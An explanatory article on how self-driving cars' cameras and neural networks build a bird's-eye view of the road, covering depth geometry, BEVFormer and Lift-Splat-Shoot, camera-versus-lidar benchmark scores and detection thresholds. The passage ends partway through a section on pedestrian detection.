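# How a self-driving car's cameras build a picture of the road, and what displays of that picture show and hide

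## The cameras, the software and the screen

Many new cars have cameras on all sides, and onboard software turns their images into a description of the road that includes where the lanes go, where other vehicles and people are, how fast they are moving, and which ground is free to drive on. Engineers call this part of the software perception. The description is used by a system that assists a human driver in the cars people buy, and by one that drives alone in robotaxis. It consists of numbers that change many times a second, and nobody can read it directly, so engineers, outside researchers and drivers rely on pictures made from it, such as coloured boxes drawn over a video or the simplified traffic on a Tesla's touchscreen. These pictures come from different points in the software and leave out different things. A picture can look right when the description behind it is wrong, or look wrong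 when the description is right.

### From a street to a screen

In this example, a car drives along a two-lane city street at 50 km/h. A delivery van is stopped at the kerb ahead, a cyclist is about to pass the van, and the traffic light beyond them is green.

Light from the street passes through the car's lenses and lands on the camera sensors, chips with millions of light-sensitive points that each record a brightness. Each sensor outputs a flat grid of numbers with no distances in it. A van in the image could be large and far away or small and close, and no single pixel is enough to tell which.

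The images then go to a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers engineers have tuned on examples. It converts each image into features, numbers that respond to edges and textures in the network's early layers and to things like wheels, legs or lane paint in the later ones. The software merges the features from all the cameras into one grid of the ground seen from above, called the bird's-eye view. This requires each camera's calibration, meaning its measured lens properties, position and angle. Further layers turn the grid into a list: a stationary van 30 metres ahead, a cyclist moving at 5 metres a second, two lane edges and a green light. Other software estimates that the cyclist will probably move further out in the lane over the next few seconds to get around the van, so the car slows and leaves room.

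A graphics program meanwhile draws part of the list, such as a van, a bicycle and lane lines. In a Tesla, it also draws the car's intended path as a blue line. According to Tesla's support page for owners, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, this line shows that the driving system is active. The bicycle on the screen is a stock drawing placed where the software estimates a bicycle to be. If the list contains no cyclist, the screen shows none, even if the cameras recorded one.

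The software repeats these steps continuously. *NVAutoNet* (Pham, 2024) describes a perception network that takes synchronized camera images, outputs obstacles, free space and parking spaces, and runs at 53 frames per second on Nvidia's Orin car computer. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 26 centimetres between frames. Software that needs more computation is slower. The perception module of Apollo 10.0, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, reaches five updates a second on one Orin, according to *Physical AI and Large Language Models in Autonomous Driving*, a set of online technical notes by DeepDataMiningLearning. At the same speed, the car moves 2.8 metres between those updates.

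### Who watches the road

Who is responsible for driving determines how much it matters that a human can check the picture. The industry's common scale for driving automation comes from the engineering association SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes warning systems from driving automation because they neither do any of the driving nor change the driver's part in it.

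SAE's scale runs from 0 to 5, and the important division is between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a US group that educates the public about the subject, reproduces SAE's chart. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help such as automatic emergency braking. A Level 1 feature steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both at once. At all three levels the human is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and must supervise constantly. A Level 3 feature, such as a traffic jam chauffeur, does the driving under limited conditions, but the human must take over on request. Level 4 needs no human to take over within its limits, as with a driverless taxi in one city, and Level 5 would do the same everywhere. Level 2 is usually called "driver assistance", and "automated driving" means Level 4 when applied to robotaxis.

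NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sums up the lower half of the scale as "You Drive, You Monitor". It states that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times, and it avoids the term "self-driving" because people too often misread it as describing what drivers may do today. Tesla uses the term in the name of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which changes lanes, turns at junctions and follows a route. Tesla tells buyers that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. The Israeli supplier Mobileye sells carmakers a comparable system, SuperVision, as "hands-off, eyes-on", and a step above it, Chauffeur, as "eyes-off". Tesla now runs robotaxis too, and its two-seat Cybercab began giving public rides in Dallas in November 2026, as Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reported, but the supervised system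 in customers' cars remains driver assistance.

The driver of a Level 2 car can compare the drawing on the screen with the view through the windscreen, but may also be lulled by it into paying less attention. A robotaxi passenger isn't driving, so has nothing to act on if the drawing is wrong.

### Three camera arrays

A camera array is the set of cameras whose fields of view together cover the car's surroundings. Tesla's *Cameras*, from the Model Y owner's manual, lists eight on the outside: one above the grille on the front bumper, two at the top of the windscreen, one in each door pillar, one on each front fender and one above the rear number plate. Another in the cabin watches the driver. The Model 3 manual marks the bumper camera "if equipped", so the count varies by car. Neither manual gives the cameras' ranges. Not Tesla App's *Tesla's cameras around placed strategically around the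 vehicle*, an unofficial guide, gives the rear camera a range of up to 50 metres and describes the fender cameras as pointing backwards at about 45 degrees. Electrek's *Here's what Tesla's Autopilot 2.0 can see with its 8 cameras* gives ranges of 250, 150 and 60 metres for the three forward cameras in an older layout.

The car also has to determine the exact position of its cameras after delivery or repair. Tesla says this calibration typically takes 20 to 25 miles of driving and needs clearly visible lane markings, including those of neighbouring lanes.

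Tesla's first Autopilot package combined cameras with a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, according to an InsideEVs article from when the company dropped the ultrasonic sensors. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary from NHTSA's defects office, says the move away from radar began in mid-2021 and describes FSD as relying only on cameras to detect the road ahead.

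Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, made the opposite spending choice. Its sixth-generation vehicle has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024). A lidar measures distance by sending out laser light and detecting what returns. A radar does something similar with radio waves, and also measures speed. Waymo does not publish which way each camera points. It claims overlapping views all around the vehicle up to 500 metres away, but that figure is for all the sensors together, so it cannot be compared with Electrek's 250. The previous generation had 29 cameras and 5 lidars (Highways News, *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*). Waymo (2026) credited the drop in cameras to 17-megapixel sensors, which cover the surroundings with fewer units than 5- or 8-megapixel ones would need. Short-range lidars cover the same areas as the cameras, so the software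 can attach measured distances to the image. The vehicle also has microphones to pick up sirens.

Mobileye publishes the most detail about its cameras. Its SuperVision system has 11. Seven have 8-megapixel sensors: a main camera with a 120-degree field of view, a narrow one with 28 degrees, two on each side with 100 degrees (one facing forward, one back) and a rear camera with 60. Four 3-megapixel cameras with 195 degrees each cover the area close to the car. Even without the close-range cameras and the narrow one, the fields of view add up to 580 degrees, against 360 in a full circle, so they overlap. A cyclist may therefore appear in two images at once, which helps the software estimate distance but also requires it to recognise that both images show the same cyclist.

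A narrower lens puts more pixels on a distant object. An 8-megapixel image is usually about 3,840 pixels wide. If those pixels are spread evenly over 120 degrees, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 100 metres away is about 9 pixels across. Through the 28-degree lens, the same pedestrian is about 39 pixels across. SuperVision's specification also includes one front radar, though Mobileye marked it as optional in its 2024 product list.

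There is a long and fairly bitter dispute over whether cameras can do the job alone. Elon Musk thinks they can, mainly because people built the road system for eyes and brains, so a general solution will need cameras and artificial neural networks, as quoted in IoT World Today's *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors From Autopilot*. He called lidar "a seductive local maximum", a good answer that leads away from the best one. Waymo uses lidar and radar as well, mainly for redundancy, since they still provide data when rain, dirt or darkness limits a camera. The technical literature gives some support to both positions. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving*, list changing light, hidden objects and errors in estimated depth as the weak points of cameras, but they also fault lidar for sparse data and for losses in bad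 weather. Musk's argument shows that vision is enough with a human brain behind it, but not that a present-day network in a car computer is good enough, and NHTSA's defects office is investigating FSD crashes in glare and other poor visibility. Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles show that the combination works where Waymo drives, though they cannot show that cameras alone would have failed there. Mobileye's catalogue is perhaps the most telling evidence, because the company sells both kinds of system and adds other sensors as the human stops watching. Its supervised product uses cameras and an optional radar, while its most heavily equipped version in the 2024 list has 13 cameras, surround radars and 3 lidars.

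### What the software does with the images

The classic design has three parts. Perception describes the current scene, including the van, the cyclist and the lanes. Prediction estimates a likely path for each moving road user over the next few seconds. The planner picks the car's own path and speed. Errors can occur in any of the three, and a display of the perception output will not reveal a bad prediction about a correctly detected cyclist.

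Tesla's *AI & Robotics*, an undated recruiting page, describes a system made up of many networks. Some process images from one camera to classify pixels, detect objects and estimate depth. Bird's-eye-view networks use video from all the cameras to output the road layout, fixed structures and 3D objects. A full build has 48 networks, takes 70,000 hours of graphics-chip time to train (eight years on one chip) and outputs 1,000 separate sets of predictions at each time step. Tesla's November 2026 release notes instead refer to an "end-to-end driving network", which engineers train as a whole to turn camera images into a driving path.

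To train the network, developers feed it an image for which they already have the right answer, measure how far its output is from that answer, adjust its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The right answer is called ground truth, meaning a record of what was really there. People can draw it by hand, or a lidar can measure it. Tesla builds much of it automatically, combining data from a car's sensors "across space and time". A van that is a smudge at 100 metres is large and clear four seconds later, and software can use the later measurement to label the earlier frame. This costs little and scales to a fleet that Tesla's *The Future of Transport* puts at over six million vehicles, with training data worth more than 100 years of driving. But if the cameras never captured an object clearly in any frame, the object can be missing both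 from the network's output and from the ground truth used to check it. Ground truth from a different sensor does not depend on what the cameras captured.

Misses and phantoms are also defined by comparison with ground truth. A miss is a real object that the system fails to report, and a phantom is a reported object that is not there. The network gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, and developers set a threshold below which detections are discarded. The choice of threshold affects both kinds of error. Suppose the cyclist, half hidden by the van, scores 0.4 and a shadow on the road scores 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the system misses the cyclist. With a threshold of 0.3, it reports the cyclist but also a phantom, and the car may brake hard for nothing with traffic behind it. A threshold of 0.37 would get both right here, but it would produce a phantom on another street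 where a shadow scores 0.45.

The score is also not a probability in the everyday sense. If it were, about 80 of every 100 detections scored 0.8 would be real. Basic training does not guarantee this, and the only way to check is to compare the detections with ground truth. Drivers almost never see the score, but displays sometimes show some of the uncertainty. Tesla tells owners that when the notification for a traffic light shows no colour, the car has not confirmed the light's state.

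### Four kinds of picture

The software makes 1,000 sets of predictions at every step, so any picture people see shows only a selection. Four kinds of picture are in use, and they differ first in where in the software they come from.

- An overlay starts from the outputs of perception, such as boxes, lane lines and labels, and draws them on top of the camera image, so that a viewer can compare the two.
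- An attribution map starts from inside a network, working back from one of its outputs to a heat map that estimates which pixels influenced that output.
- A driver display starts from the list of detected objects, or the part of it that the carmaker chooses to show, and draws a new scene on the car's own screen, which in Tesla's earlier versions meant simplified 3D models, coloured lines and symbols, as Dagens PS's *Musk om Teslas nya funktion* (2026) described them.
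- A generated view is a driver display that starts earlier, from the features that a network has extracted from the camera images, and has a generative network turn them into realistic video, which is how Tesla's Reality View works by Musk's account in Teslarati.

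## How separate camera images become one view from above

To place a van in the bird's-eye view, the software combines geometry with learned estimates to calculate how far away the van is. If that distance is wrong, the van will be in the wrong place in the bird's-eye view and in every picture made from it.

### From a pixel to a distance

Engineers treat a camera as a pinhole. Light from each point in the street travels in a straight line through a single opening and lands on the sensor behind it. Let Z be a point's distance straight ahead of the camera in metres, X its distance to the right and Y its distance below the camera. The point then appears x pixels to the right of the image's centre and y pixels below it, with

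x = f · X / Z and y = f · Y / Z.

Here f is the focal length in pixels, which is larger for a lens with a narrower field of view. If X, Y and Z all double, x and y stay the same, so the point could lie anywhere along a ray that starts at the camera.

Calibration provides the constants for each camera. The intrinsic constants are the focal length f, the image's centre and a correction for the way the lens bends straight lines. The extrinsic constants are the camera's position and angle on the car. With both sets, software can calculate which pixel of which camera any point around the car should land on. Calculating the point from a pixel also requires the point's distance from the camera.

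The road surface can supply it. Suppose the road is flat, the camera points level and the van's tyres are visible. The spot where they touch the ground is as far below the camera as the camera is above the road, so Y equals the camera's height h. The formula then becomes

Z = f · h / y,

where y is the number of pixel rows between the horizon and the point of contact.

In the image from a camera with focal length f = 1,200 pixels, mounted at height h = 1.4 metres, the van 30 metres ahead touches the road 56 rows below the horizon. An object at 50 metres touches it about 34 rows below, and one at 100 metres about 17, so the 50 metres of road between them fit into 17 rows. If the software misplaces the contact point by one row, its distance estimate shifts by about 1.5 metres at 50 metres and about 6 metres at 100. The error per row is roughly Z² / (f · h) metres, so it grows with the square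 of the distance Z.

Errors in the camera's angle matter even more. If the camera tilts 0.1 degrees further down than its calibration states, the horizon moves by two rows, and the distance estimate shifts by about 3 metres at 50 metres and 12 metres at 100. Braking can easily tip a car's nose down by more than that. The tilt error is roughly Z² / h times the angle. Mounting the camera higher therefore reduces it, but a longer lens doesn't, because f cancels out. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026), a dataset recorded from a heavy lorry, kept its camera angles accurate to within 0.015 degrees. In the example car, even an error that small would shift the estimated position of an object at 200 metres by about 7.5 metres. Tesla's calibration drive probably needs visible lane markings because parallel lines on a straight road meet at the horizon in the image, which shows where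 the horizon is.

The formula also assumes that the road is flat. If the road rises half a metre over the next 50 metres, the formula puts a car standing at that point 78 metres away.

Size is the other simple cue. An object of known height H that takes up n rows in the image is f · H / n metres away. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at 100 metres takes up about 20 rows, and an error of one row changes the estimate by about 5 metres. If a person at that distance is 1.5 metres tall but is assumed to be 1.7, the estimate will be 113 metres. Researchers still use the rule where nothing better is available. *Telescope* (2026), a paper about detecting very distant objects, describes assigning distances from the height of each object's box, the lens data and an average height for each class.

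The earliest methods for making a view from above used a technique called inverse perspective mapping. They applied the ground formula to the whole image, moving every pixel to the place where its ray would meet a flat road. Gong and colleagues describe these methods as fragile in complex scenes. The formula places lane paint correctly because the paint lies on the road, but it misplaces anything above the road. A point on the van's rear door one metre above the ground is only 0.4 metres below the camera, so its ray meets the road 105 metres away, far beyond the van. The van becomes a streak from 30 metres to the far end of the picture, and points higher than the camera are missing because their rays never meet the road.

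### Overlapping cameras and a moving car

When two cameras record the same object from different places, each gives a ray towards it, and the object is where the rays cross. If the cameras are B metres apart, the object's position in the two images differs by d = f · B / Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels and Z is the object's distance in metres. With cameras one metre apart, the shift is 24 pixels for an object at 50 metres and 12 pixels at 100. A one-pixel error in the shift changes the estimated distance by about 2 metres at 50 metres and 8 metres at 100, so the error grows with the square of the distance here too.

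Carmakers mostly arrange cameras to cover everything once, though, and the overlaps are narrow. Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, note that the fields of view overlap only a little in nuScenes, the public dataset used in most research on camera perception. It contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded with six cameras and a lidar. Overlap doesn't guarantee accuracy. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, cite earlier work that found location errors concentrated in the overlapping regions, probably because an object there sits at the edge of both images and each image may contain only half of it.

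The car's motion gives each camera a second viewpoint. At 50 km/h a car covers about 7 metres in half a second, so two frames taken half a second apart work like images from two cameras 7 metres apart. A parked car 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side moves from 96 to 112 pixels from the image centre, which is easy to measure. A stopped car the same distance directly ahead stays in the centre and only grows, from 43 pixels wide to 50. A car ahead driving at the same speed doesn't change in the image, and neither would a very distant stationary object, so motion helps least with traffic in the car's own lane.

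Newer detectors use this effect to different degrees. *PQR3D* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BEVStereo, which matches neighbouring frames against each other, and SOLOFusion, which combines coarse matching over a long stretch of time with fine matching over a short one. The rest of the distance estimate has to come from what a network has learned about single images.

### What learned depth relies on

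In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested whether a trained network judges distance from the familiar size of cars, as a person would. The network, MonoDepth, outputs a distance for every pixel of one image. The researchers cut cars out of photographs and pasted them into other street scenes at up to three times the original distance. In one set of images they changed both the car's size and its vertical position, as a real change in distance would. In another they changed only the position, and in a third only the size.

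When the car's height in the image and its apparent size both changed with distance, MonoDepth's estimates stayed close to the correct distance. When only the height changed, the estimates still tracked distance but were slightly too high and more scattered. When only the size changed, the estimate stayed the same. MonoDepth had learned the ground-contact formula and did not use the car's apparent size.

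The network also has the same weakness as the formula. When the researchers cropped the images higher or lower to imitate a camera tilted by up to 2 or 3 degrees, only about 70 percent of the shift appeared in the network's depth map, and its estimated distances to obstacles changed with the tilt. Objects absent from the training data caused worse errors. When the researchers pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, the network showed only flat road surface. It detected both once the researchers added a dark shadow underneath, though it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors. When the researchers removed all of a car except its bottom and side edges, the network still showed an almost complete car.

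The experiment tested one network from 2017, trained on one dataset, and van Dijk and de Croon say they do not know whether others behave the same way. A network with several cameras and past frames has more information to use. Still, the experiment shows that a network can do well on a standard depth test by using a shortcut that depends on a visible edge where the object meets the road. For the cyclist beside the van, that edge may not be visible if a parked car hides the wheels.

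### Lift-Splat-Shoot: spreading pixels along their rays

Philion and Fidler's method, published in 2020, became the model for a whole family of systems. The name lists its three stages. In the "lift" stage, a network processes each image separately, shrunk to 128 by 352 pixels. For each position in the image it outputs two things. One is a set of feature numbers, c, which describe what is there. The other is a set of probabilities, one for each distance from 4 to 45 metres in steps of one metre, which add up to 1. The software then places a copy of the features at every one of those distances along the ray and multiplies each copy by its probability:

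c(d) = α(d) · c,

where α(d) is the probability of distance d. Suppose that for a spot on the van's rear door the network gives 0.1 for 29 metres, 0.7 for 30 and 0.2 for 31. Most of the "van" features end up at 30 metres, with weaker traces on either side.

In the "splat" stage, the software uses the calibration to calculate where each point lies relative to the car, ignoring the point's height. It adds the point's features to a ground grid of 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide, which extends 50 metres ahead of the car, behind it and to each side. Features from all six cameras go into the same grid, so an object that appears in two images is represented by features from both. A second network then processes the grid like an ordinary image and marks, for example, which cells contain vehicles. The "shoot" stage is a simple planner that lays 1,000 template paths over the grid and picks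 the one with the best score.

During training, the developers compare only the network's finished view from above with the ground truth. They don't give it the correct distances, so training adjusts the depth probabilities only through their effect on that view. The probabilities show where the network puts its features, but they may not be a good estimate of an object's actual distance.

Because the method takes calibration as an input, it copes with a changed camera array better than a network trained to work with only one array. Philion and Fidler trained it on four of the six nuScenes cameras, then added the other two without retraining. Its overlap score for cars (the area covered by both predicted and actual cars, divided by the area covered by either) rose from 26.5 to 27.9. They also ran the nuScenes version on data from Lyft's test cars, which had entirely different cameras. It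 scored 21.4, about half the 43.1 scored by a version trained on Lyft's own data.

A comparison with lidar shows how much accuracy the camera network loses by estimating depth. On nuScenes it scored 32.1 for vehicles, while a similar network that got its distances from a single lidar scan scored 44.5. On the Lyft data the gap was wider, 44.6 against 76.2. For drivable road the scores were close, 70.8 against 74.9, because road lies on the ground, where distance is easy to infer. Philion and Fidler expected that cameras would need video to catch up with lidar.

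### How a wrong distance smears or doubles an object

When the network's distance estimate is uncertain, it spreads the probability over several distances. Say the cyclist is 20 metres away and the network gives ten neighbouring distances a probability of 0.1 each. The cyclist becomes a streak ten metres long, and each cell on it holds a tenth of the features. The second network may place a single cyclist somewhere on the streak, possibly several metres off. It may also miss the cyclist, because the features in each cell are too weak to produce a score above the threshold.

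Doubling happens when the distance probabilities have two peaks. A patch at the cyclist's edge covers part of the cyclist and part of a wall 20 metres further on, so the network may give each distance a probability of 0.5 and put cyclist features in both places. Doubling can also happen if the network estimates the cyclist's distance as 18 metres using the front camera's image and 21 metres using the side camera's. The grid then holds two cyclists where there is only one, and a planner may brake for the wrong one.

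This problem is common enough that researchers train detectors to avoid it. Ye and colleagues describe RayDN, a detector trained with false objects placed on the same rays as real ones, so that it learns to reject the copies. Adding a lidar doesn't remove the problem entirely. *CLOCs-R* (2026), a paper on combining sensors, reports that errors in camera depth leave the camera and lidar grids slightly misaligned in BEVFusion, a well-known design that merges the two.

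This kind of error is easy to recognise from above because the streaks and copies all lie on lines that lead back to a camera. It is barely visible on the camera image, where a box at the right distance and a copy further along the same ray cover nearly the same pixels. In the earlier example, an error of 6 metres at 100 metres moves the bottom of the box by one row of pixels. An overlay on video can therefore look correct while the grid the planner uses is wrong.

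One remedy is to train the depth estimate against real measurements. BEVDepth does this with lidar, and Ye and colleagues credit it with better depth quality. Systems like this count as camera-only because they need no lidar when they run. *Bridging Perspectives* (2025), for instance, evaluates in the official camera-only setting of nuScenes, where lidar is still available to supervise training. A camera-only result therefore shows what a car can do without lidar on board, but the developer may have needed lidar to build the system.

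### BEVFormer: starting from the ground

The direction of the calculation can also be reversed, so that it begins with a patch of ground and looks for the pixels that show it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFormer*, do this with a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre wide, which covers 51 metres in every direction. Each cell starts with a set of numbers that training has tuned, called a query. For each cell the software:

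1. places four points on a vertical line through it, at heights from 5 metres below the reference level to 3 metres above, since an object there could appear at any of them;
2. uses the calibration to calculate where those points fall in the camera images, which is usually in only one or two of the six;
3. collects image features from a few positions around each of those points, with the network choosing the exact positions and how much weight each gets;
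4. adds them up to update the cell.

BEVFormer repeats this in six layers, and ordinary detection and mapping networks then work on the finished grid.

BEVFormer has no step that estimates depth, so an early mistake about distance cannot affect later steps. Distance is still ambiguous, because cells along the same line of sight draw on overlapping parts of the image. The network has to infer from context which of them contains a van. Engineers can plot Lift-Splat-Shoot's depth probabilities to see why it put a car in the wrong place, but BEVFormer has no equivalent intermediate result.

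The software also keeps the previous grid, shifts it to account for how far the car has driven, and updates each cell using the old grid around the same spot. The network learns how far from that spot to take information, because other vehicles have moved in the meantime. The previous grid already contains information from the one before, so older frames have some effect without the software having to store them.

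Li and colleagues measured the benefit of memory with the nuScenes detection score (NDS). Half of the score is mean average precision, which rewards finding objects without reporting ones that aren't there. The other half reflects errors in position, size, heading, speed and details such as whether a car is parked. With one frame, BEVFormer scored 44.8 out of 100. Training with four frames raised this to 51.7, and a fifth frame did not raise it further. The average error in speed fell from 0.80 to 0.39 metres per second, as expected, because a single image contains almost no information about speed. Among objects less than 40 percent visible, the network with memory found over 6 percentage points more than the version without it. In one scene, it kept track of two buses behind boards, which the version without memory missed.

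Like Philion and Fidler, Li and colleagues tested what happens when the calibration is wrong. At their harshest setting, with typical errors of about 2 degrees around each axis and 4 to 5 centimetres in position, NDS fell by 14 percent, or by 9 percent for a version trained on deliberately disturbed calibration. These losses look small next to the metres of error that a tenth of a degree causes in the ground formula, both because a network can draw on other cues and because the scoring is lenient. A sideways error of 2 degrees moves an object at 50 metres by less than 2 metres, which still earns partial credit on nuScenes.

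BEVFormer was also slow, running at 1.7 frames a second on a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, a car at 50 km/h would travel 8 metres between updates. Extracting features from the images took most of the time, while building the grid took 130 of about 540 milliseconds.

### Keeping a list instead of a grid

Most of a grid's computation goes to empty road. Ghilotti and colleagues point out that the computation also grows quickly with distance, because the number of cells increases with the square of the range. BEVFormer's grid has 40,000 cells. A grid with the same cell size that reached 400 metres would need about 2.4 million.

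Many of the strongest camera detectors avoid this by working with a list of candidate objects. DETR3D, an early example, starts with 900 candidates at learned positions around the car. It projects each candidate's centre into the images, collects features there, corrects the position and repeats the process. Candidates that match nothing get low scores and drop out. The memory can also be a list of objects. *Exploring Object-Centric Temporal Modeling for Efficient Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2023) introduced StreamPETR, which passes only its most confident objects from one frame to the next. Adding this memory to DETR3D raised mAP by 4.9 points and NDS by 6.8, with little effect on speed.

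A short list of objects takes little memory, but Ye and colleagues argue that inaccurate entries from earlier frames can affect later results, and that the system has to reset its memory whenever the video changes. Their PQR3D instead takes a short window of frames, passes high-confidence objects from the oldest to the newest, and then discards everything. In their comparison, this added 1.1 points of NDS, while carrying the list on indefinitely added only 0.2. The 0.2 gain is far smaller than the one StreamPETR's memory gave DETR3D, probably because their baseline already drew features from several frames.

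A more basic limit is that a list of objects includes only the kinds the network has learned to recognize and doesn't describe the ground between them. A system that needs to find free space or obstacles of other kinds therefore also needs some kind of grid, such as an occupancy grid.

### Camera scores next to lidar scores

Newer detectors score higher than Lift-Splat-Shoot and BEVFormer. Ye and colleagues list the results of camera-only detectors on the nuScenes test set up to September 2026, and the best score about 15 NDS points above BEVFormer. *CAM3DNet*, from April 2026, is a more typical recent entry. All the scores below come from the same test set and include two systems with lidar for comparison.

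| Detector | Sensors | NDS | mAP | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer (2022) | cameras | 56.9 | 48.1 | Li and colleagues |
| CAM3DNet (2026) | cameras | 64.1 | 57.1 | *CAM3DNet* |
| RoPETR (2025) | cameras | 69.0 | 61.9 | Ye and colleagues |
| RoPETR-e (2025), with test-time augmentation | cameras | 70.9 | 64.8 | Ye and colleagues |
| PQR3D (2026), with future frames | cameras | 71.6 | 64.9 | Ye and colleagues |
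| CenterPoint (2021) | lidar | 65.5 | 58.0 | Li and colleagues |
| BEVFusion (2022) | lidar and cameras | 72.9 | 70.2 | *CLOCs-R* |

The top camera entry uses frames recorded after the moment it describes. That is fine for labelling recorded video, but a moving car would have to wait for those frames. RoPETR-e uses test-time augmentation, which means it processes altered copies of the same images and combines the answers, and this takes several times as much computation. Of the listed detectors that use neither method, RoPETR has the highest NDS, 69.0. Most of the leading entries also use a very large image network. PQR3D scored 58.2 on the nuScenes validation set with a much smaller network and smaller images, and a car's computer may be limited to something closer to that size.

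Even so, the best camera systems now beat CenterPoint, a lidar system that was well ahead of them in 2022. Lidar systems have also improved, so comparing cameras with lidar detectors from 2021 and 2022 makes the cameras look more competitive than they are. The best camera systems score close to BEVFusion, which uses both sensors, on NDS but about 5 points lower on mAP. Cameras and lidar work better together. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) reports that learned fusion with cameras added 7.4 points of mAP to CenterPoint on the validation set.

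How much of the gap is visible depends on how strictly the benchmark scores position. On nuScenes, a detection can count as correct if its centre is within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 metres of the real object's centre on the ground, and mAP averages over the four limits, as *RLG-TPV* (2026) explains. An estimate that is 1.5 metres off still passes two of them. Detections on the Waymo Open Dataset are scored instead by how much the reported 3D box overlaps the real one. Li and colleagues ran BEVFormer on that dataset's vehicles and compared it with PointPillars, a lidar detector. BEVFormer's average precision was 0.44 against 0.84 when measured by centre distance, and 0.06 against 0.64 when a 70 percent overlap was required. The second pair of scores also took heading into account. The camera system had found many of the vehicles but placed them slightly wrong. For a car 4.5 metres long, an error of 80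 centimetres along its length is enough to fail the 70 percent rule, and BEVFormer's average position error on the vehicles it found was 68 centimetres, against 14 for PointPillars.

Cao and colleagues ran a camera detector (StreamPETR) and a lidar detector (TransFusion-L) over the same 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes and recorded which of the two found each one. Within 10 metres the camera detector found 81 percent and the lidar detector 84 percent. Between 30 and 50 metres the figures were 38 and 57 percent, and beyond 50 metres they were 23 and 38 percent. The camera detector did slightly better on traffic cones. It alone found 16.8 percent of them, while the lidar detector alone found 14.3 percent. Small objects return few laser points but still cover a usable patch of an image. In some of its misses, the camera detector probably found the object but put it in the wrong place. Cao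 and colleagues required the reported box to overlap the real one by 30 percent on the ground, so for a pedestrian in a box 70 centimetres wide, an error of 40 centimetres is too much. Their camera detector dates from 2023, and the nuScenes lidar is fairly sparse, with 32 beams, so newer equipment of either kind would change the numbers.

These results narrow the dispute over whether cameras are enough. Cameras now do well at finding and naming nearby road users. They still fall short mostly in locating them, and the errors grow with distance, as the geometry predicts. An error of half a metre may not matter much at a junction in town, but distances are larger in fast traffic, and the usual benchmarks hardly cover them. *Bridging Perspectives* trained and evaluated its nuScenes models within 50 metres, and used a separate dataset, Argoverse 2, to test up to 150 metres.

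Ghilotti and colleagues at Princeton and Torc Robotics, a company that develops self-driving lorries, built the TruckDrive dataset for longer ranges, with 3D labels up to 400 metres. They calculate that a loaded lorry at 120 km/h needs 150 to 200 metres to stop, while 80 metres of perception gives it about 2.4 seconds of warning. When they ran leading models on the new data, performance on 3D tasks fell by between 31 and 99 percent beyond 150 metres. Those figures cover models with various sensors, so they do not measure the performance of cameras alone. They also found that scores on nuScenes and similar urban datasets have begun to level off, with fewer new entries and smaller gains each year.

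## How vehicles and pedestrians are detected

The bird's-eye view is a grid of features, but to decide when to brake, a planner needs a list of separate objects, each with a position and a direction of travel. Engineers call each entry a detection.

### What a detection contains

A detection is a short row of numbers and labels. Most research on camera detectors uses the format from *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset of that name. Three coordinates give the centre of a 3D bounding box, three numbers give its width, length and height, and an angle gives its heading. The detector adds a velocity, a class chosen from ten (car, pedestrian, traffic cone and so on), an attribute such as sitting or standing, and a confidence score.

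For the cyclist beside the van, the row might contain a centre 24 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the right, a box 1.8 metres long, a heading parallel to the road, a speed of 5 metres a second, the class "bicycle" and a score of 0.83. Any of these entries can be wrong while the rest are right. If the heading is off by 20 degrees, software that predicts the cyclist's position one second ahead will be wrong by 1.7 metres to one side, which may determine whether it places the cyclist at the kerb or in the car's lane.

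### From candidates to a list

Early camera detectors added outputs for depth, size and heading to software that draws flat boxes on photographs, according to *CrossRay3D* (2025). Many current detectors start from a list of candidate objects instead. *CAM3DNet* uses 644 candidates at learned starting positions and 256 carried over from earlier frames. It also adds a variable number wherever an ordinary image detector has drawn a flat box, using estimated depth to place them in 3D. A labelled nuScenes frame contains about 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians on average, so the detector has to reject nearly all of its 900 or more candidates.

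Several of the remaining candidates usually describe the same object. The traditional remedy is non-maximum suppression, in which the software keeps the candidate with the highest score, deletes all others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next highest. Caesar and colleagues used this method to merge the results of six cameras in one of their baseline detectors. It can delete a real person who stands close behind another. It also fails to remove false copies that a wrong depth estimate creates further along a camera's line of sight, because they don't overlap the original.

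List-based detectors mostly avoid this step through their training. For each real object, the training procedure picks one candidate as the right answer and lowers the scores of all the others. This only works if the candidates can exchange information, so that when two are close to the same car, one of them gets a low score. *CAM3DNet* makes the exchange depend on the distance between candidates, which alone raised its mean average precision from 44.4 to 45.7. Its other additions together raised the figure to 46.0.

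### What a threshold removes

The choice of confidence threshold matters much more for some detectors than for others. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on photographs from 31 European cities containing 194,909 labelled pedestrians, all at least 60 pixels tall. It counted a pedestrian as found if a reported box overlapped the labelled one by at least half.

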